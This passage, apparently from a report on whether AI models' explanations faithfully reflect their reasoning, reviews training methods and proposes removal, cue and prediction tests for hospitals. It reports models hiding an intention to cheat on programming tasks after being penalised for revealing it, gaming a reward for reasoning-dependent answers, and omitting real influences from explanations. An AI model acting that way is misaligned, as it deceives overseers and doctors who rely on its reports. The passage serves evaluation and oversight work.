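The benefit also did not transfer between planted cues and more general changes to a question. Training models directly on the general changes improved the second model's predictions by about 2 points on a logic task and not at all on general-knowledge questions. A further experiment suggests that this is because an explanation of reasonable length can't cover everything that might have changed the answer. When the cue appeared only in the second version of the question, the model had to predict which cue to discuss, and it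 often discussed the wrong one.

Other methods have worked less well. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B to prefer answers that followed an edited checklist. The share of chemistry gradings that passed both checks rose from 52 to 73 per cent. On fact-checking, accuracy rose from 63 to 92 per cent and the model's decisions agreed more often with its own steps, but it followed edits no better than before, which a developer measuring only accuracy and consistency would have missed.

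*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a different kind of failure. A model rewarded when its answer depended on its written reasoning gave explanations no more faithful than those of a model rewarded only for accuracy. The paper suggests that the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever the text said. Results also varied more between repeated training runs than between the different rewards, so an apparent improvement in a single run could be due to chance. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It also notes that earlier trained explainers had not been shown to handle varied task formats, but found that training with rewards across several formats improved this.

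Medical developers sometimes use "faithful" to describe reasoning that medical evidence supports, as *FaithMed* (2026) does. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewards a model for grounding its answers in sources it has looked up. A moderate reward raised the model's evidence score from 58.7 to 82.6 and barely changed its accuracy, while the strongest reward led to hedging and slightly lower accuracy. A doctor can check such reasoning against the sources, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Hospitals should therefore ask vendors who advertise faithful explanations which meaning they intend.

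### Protecting the chain of thought

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), automated graders that score the reasoning along with the answer encourage fluent, confident rationalisations. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, a model that was penalised for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks learned to keep cheating without revealing the intention. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during training. This deprives developers of a direct way to correct bad reasoning, and it removes only one source of distortion. OpenAI also reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

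### Tests a hospital could run before adoption

None of these remedies is reliable enough for a hospital to assume it has worked. The hospital can check whether one has by running removal, cue and prediction tests on its own cases, once it has separately confirmed that the model's answers are accurate enough. It should test the exact model version, prompt and screen that its doctors will use. If doctors see only a summary of the reasoning, the tests should examine the summary. The cases should include plenty that the model gets wrong, and staff should set the pass marks before they see any results.

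For the removal test, staff delete each fact the explanation cites wherever it appears in the record, including old letters and prescriptions, and run the model several times. For comparison, they also delete uncited facts of similar length and rerun the unaltered record. If the answer changes after, say, 24 per cent of the cited deletions, 9 per cent of the uncited ones and 6 per cent of the plain reruns, the cited facts matter more than the uncited ones. If few of the cited deletions change the answer, staff should delete related findings together before concluding that the explanation is false.

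The cue test adds a referring doctor's opinion to some records. The opinion should be right in some cases and wrong in others, should sometimes favour a diagnosis and sometimes oppose it, and should appear both in the doctor's question and in the retrieved file. Staff then count how many explanations of the changed answers mention the opinion. If 60 out of 60 mention it, the true rate of omission could still be about 5 per cent.

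If an explanation doesn't mention the referring doctor's opinion, how much a doctor reading the explanation can infer from that depends on how often the model discloses real influences. Suppose the model agrees with the referring doctor in 100 cases, and her opinion changed its answer in 30 of them. Suppose also that explanations mention her opinion in 10 per cent of the other 70 cases, which leaves 63 that don't. If the model discloses 80 per cent of the real influences, it omits 6, so 6 of the 69 explanations that don't mention her opinion, or 9 per cent, leave out a real influence. If it discloses only 25 per cent, the figure is 26 per cent, only slightly below the 30 per cent the reader would have assumed without the explanation.

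In the prediction test, doctors who will use the system predict its answers, as the predictor models did in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues. They see the explanation for a randomly chosen half of their predictions. Some pairs of records should differ only in the referring doctor's opinion. If explanations help doctors about as much as GPT-5.2's helped the predictor models, the hospital would need roughly 300 predictions with explanations and 300 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. Ten doctors could make 60 predictions each, though the hospital would need more predictions if the doctors differed greatly in skill. Staff should report the normalized simulatability gain, which is the share of errors that the explanations removed, and the number of predictions that the explanations made worse.

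| Test | What a good result would allow | What to do after a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Doctors treat the cited facts as probable influences on the answer, but not as a complete list | Present the text as an argument about the patient, not as the model's reasons |
| Cue | Doctors treat an explanation that omits a colleague's opinion as some evidence that the model did not rely on it | Remove the opinion from the record before the model reads it, if doctors want an independent view |
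| Prediction | Doctors use the explanation to anticipate the model's answers for similar patients | Show the answer and its error rate without an explanation |

The hospital could run the model with and without the colleague's opinion and show the doctor both answers, rather than removing the opinion. The doctor would then see whether the opinion had made a difference, without relying on the model to report it.

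Even if a model does well on all three tests, an explanation that sounds right is not enough reason to accept its diagnosis. Where errors are dangerous, doctors should still record their own judgement before they see the model's. The results apply only to the model version, prompt and screen that the hospital tested, so staff would have to repeat the tests whenever one of these changed.
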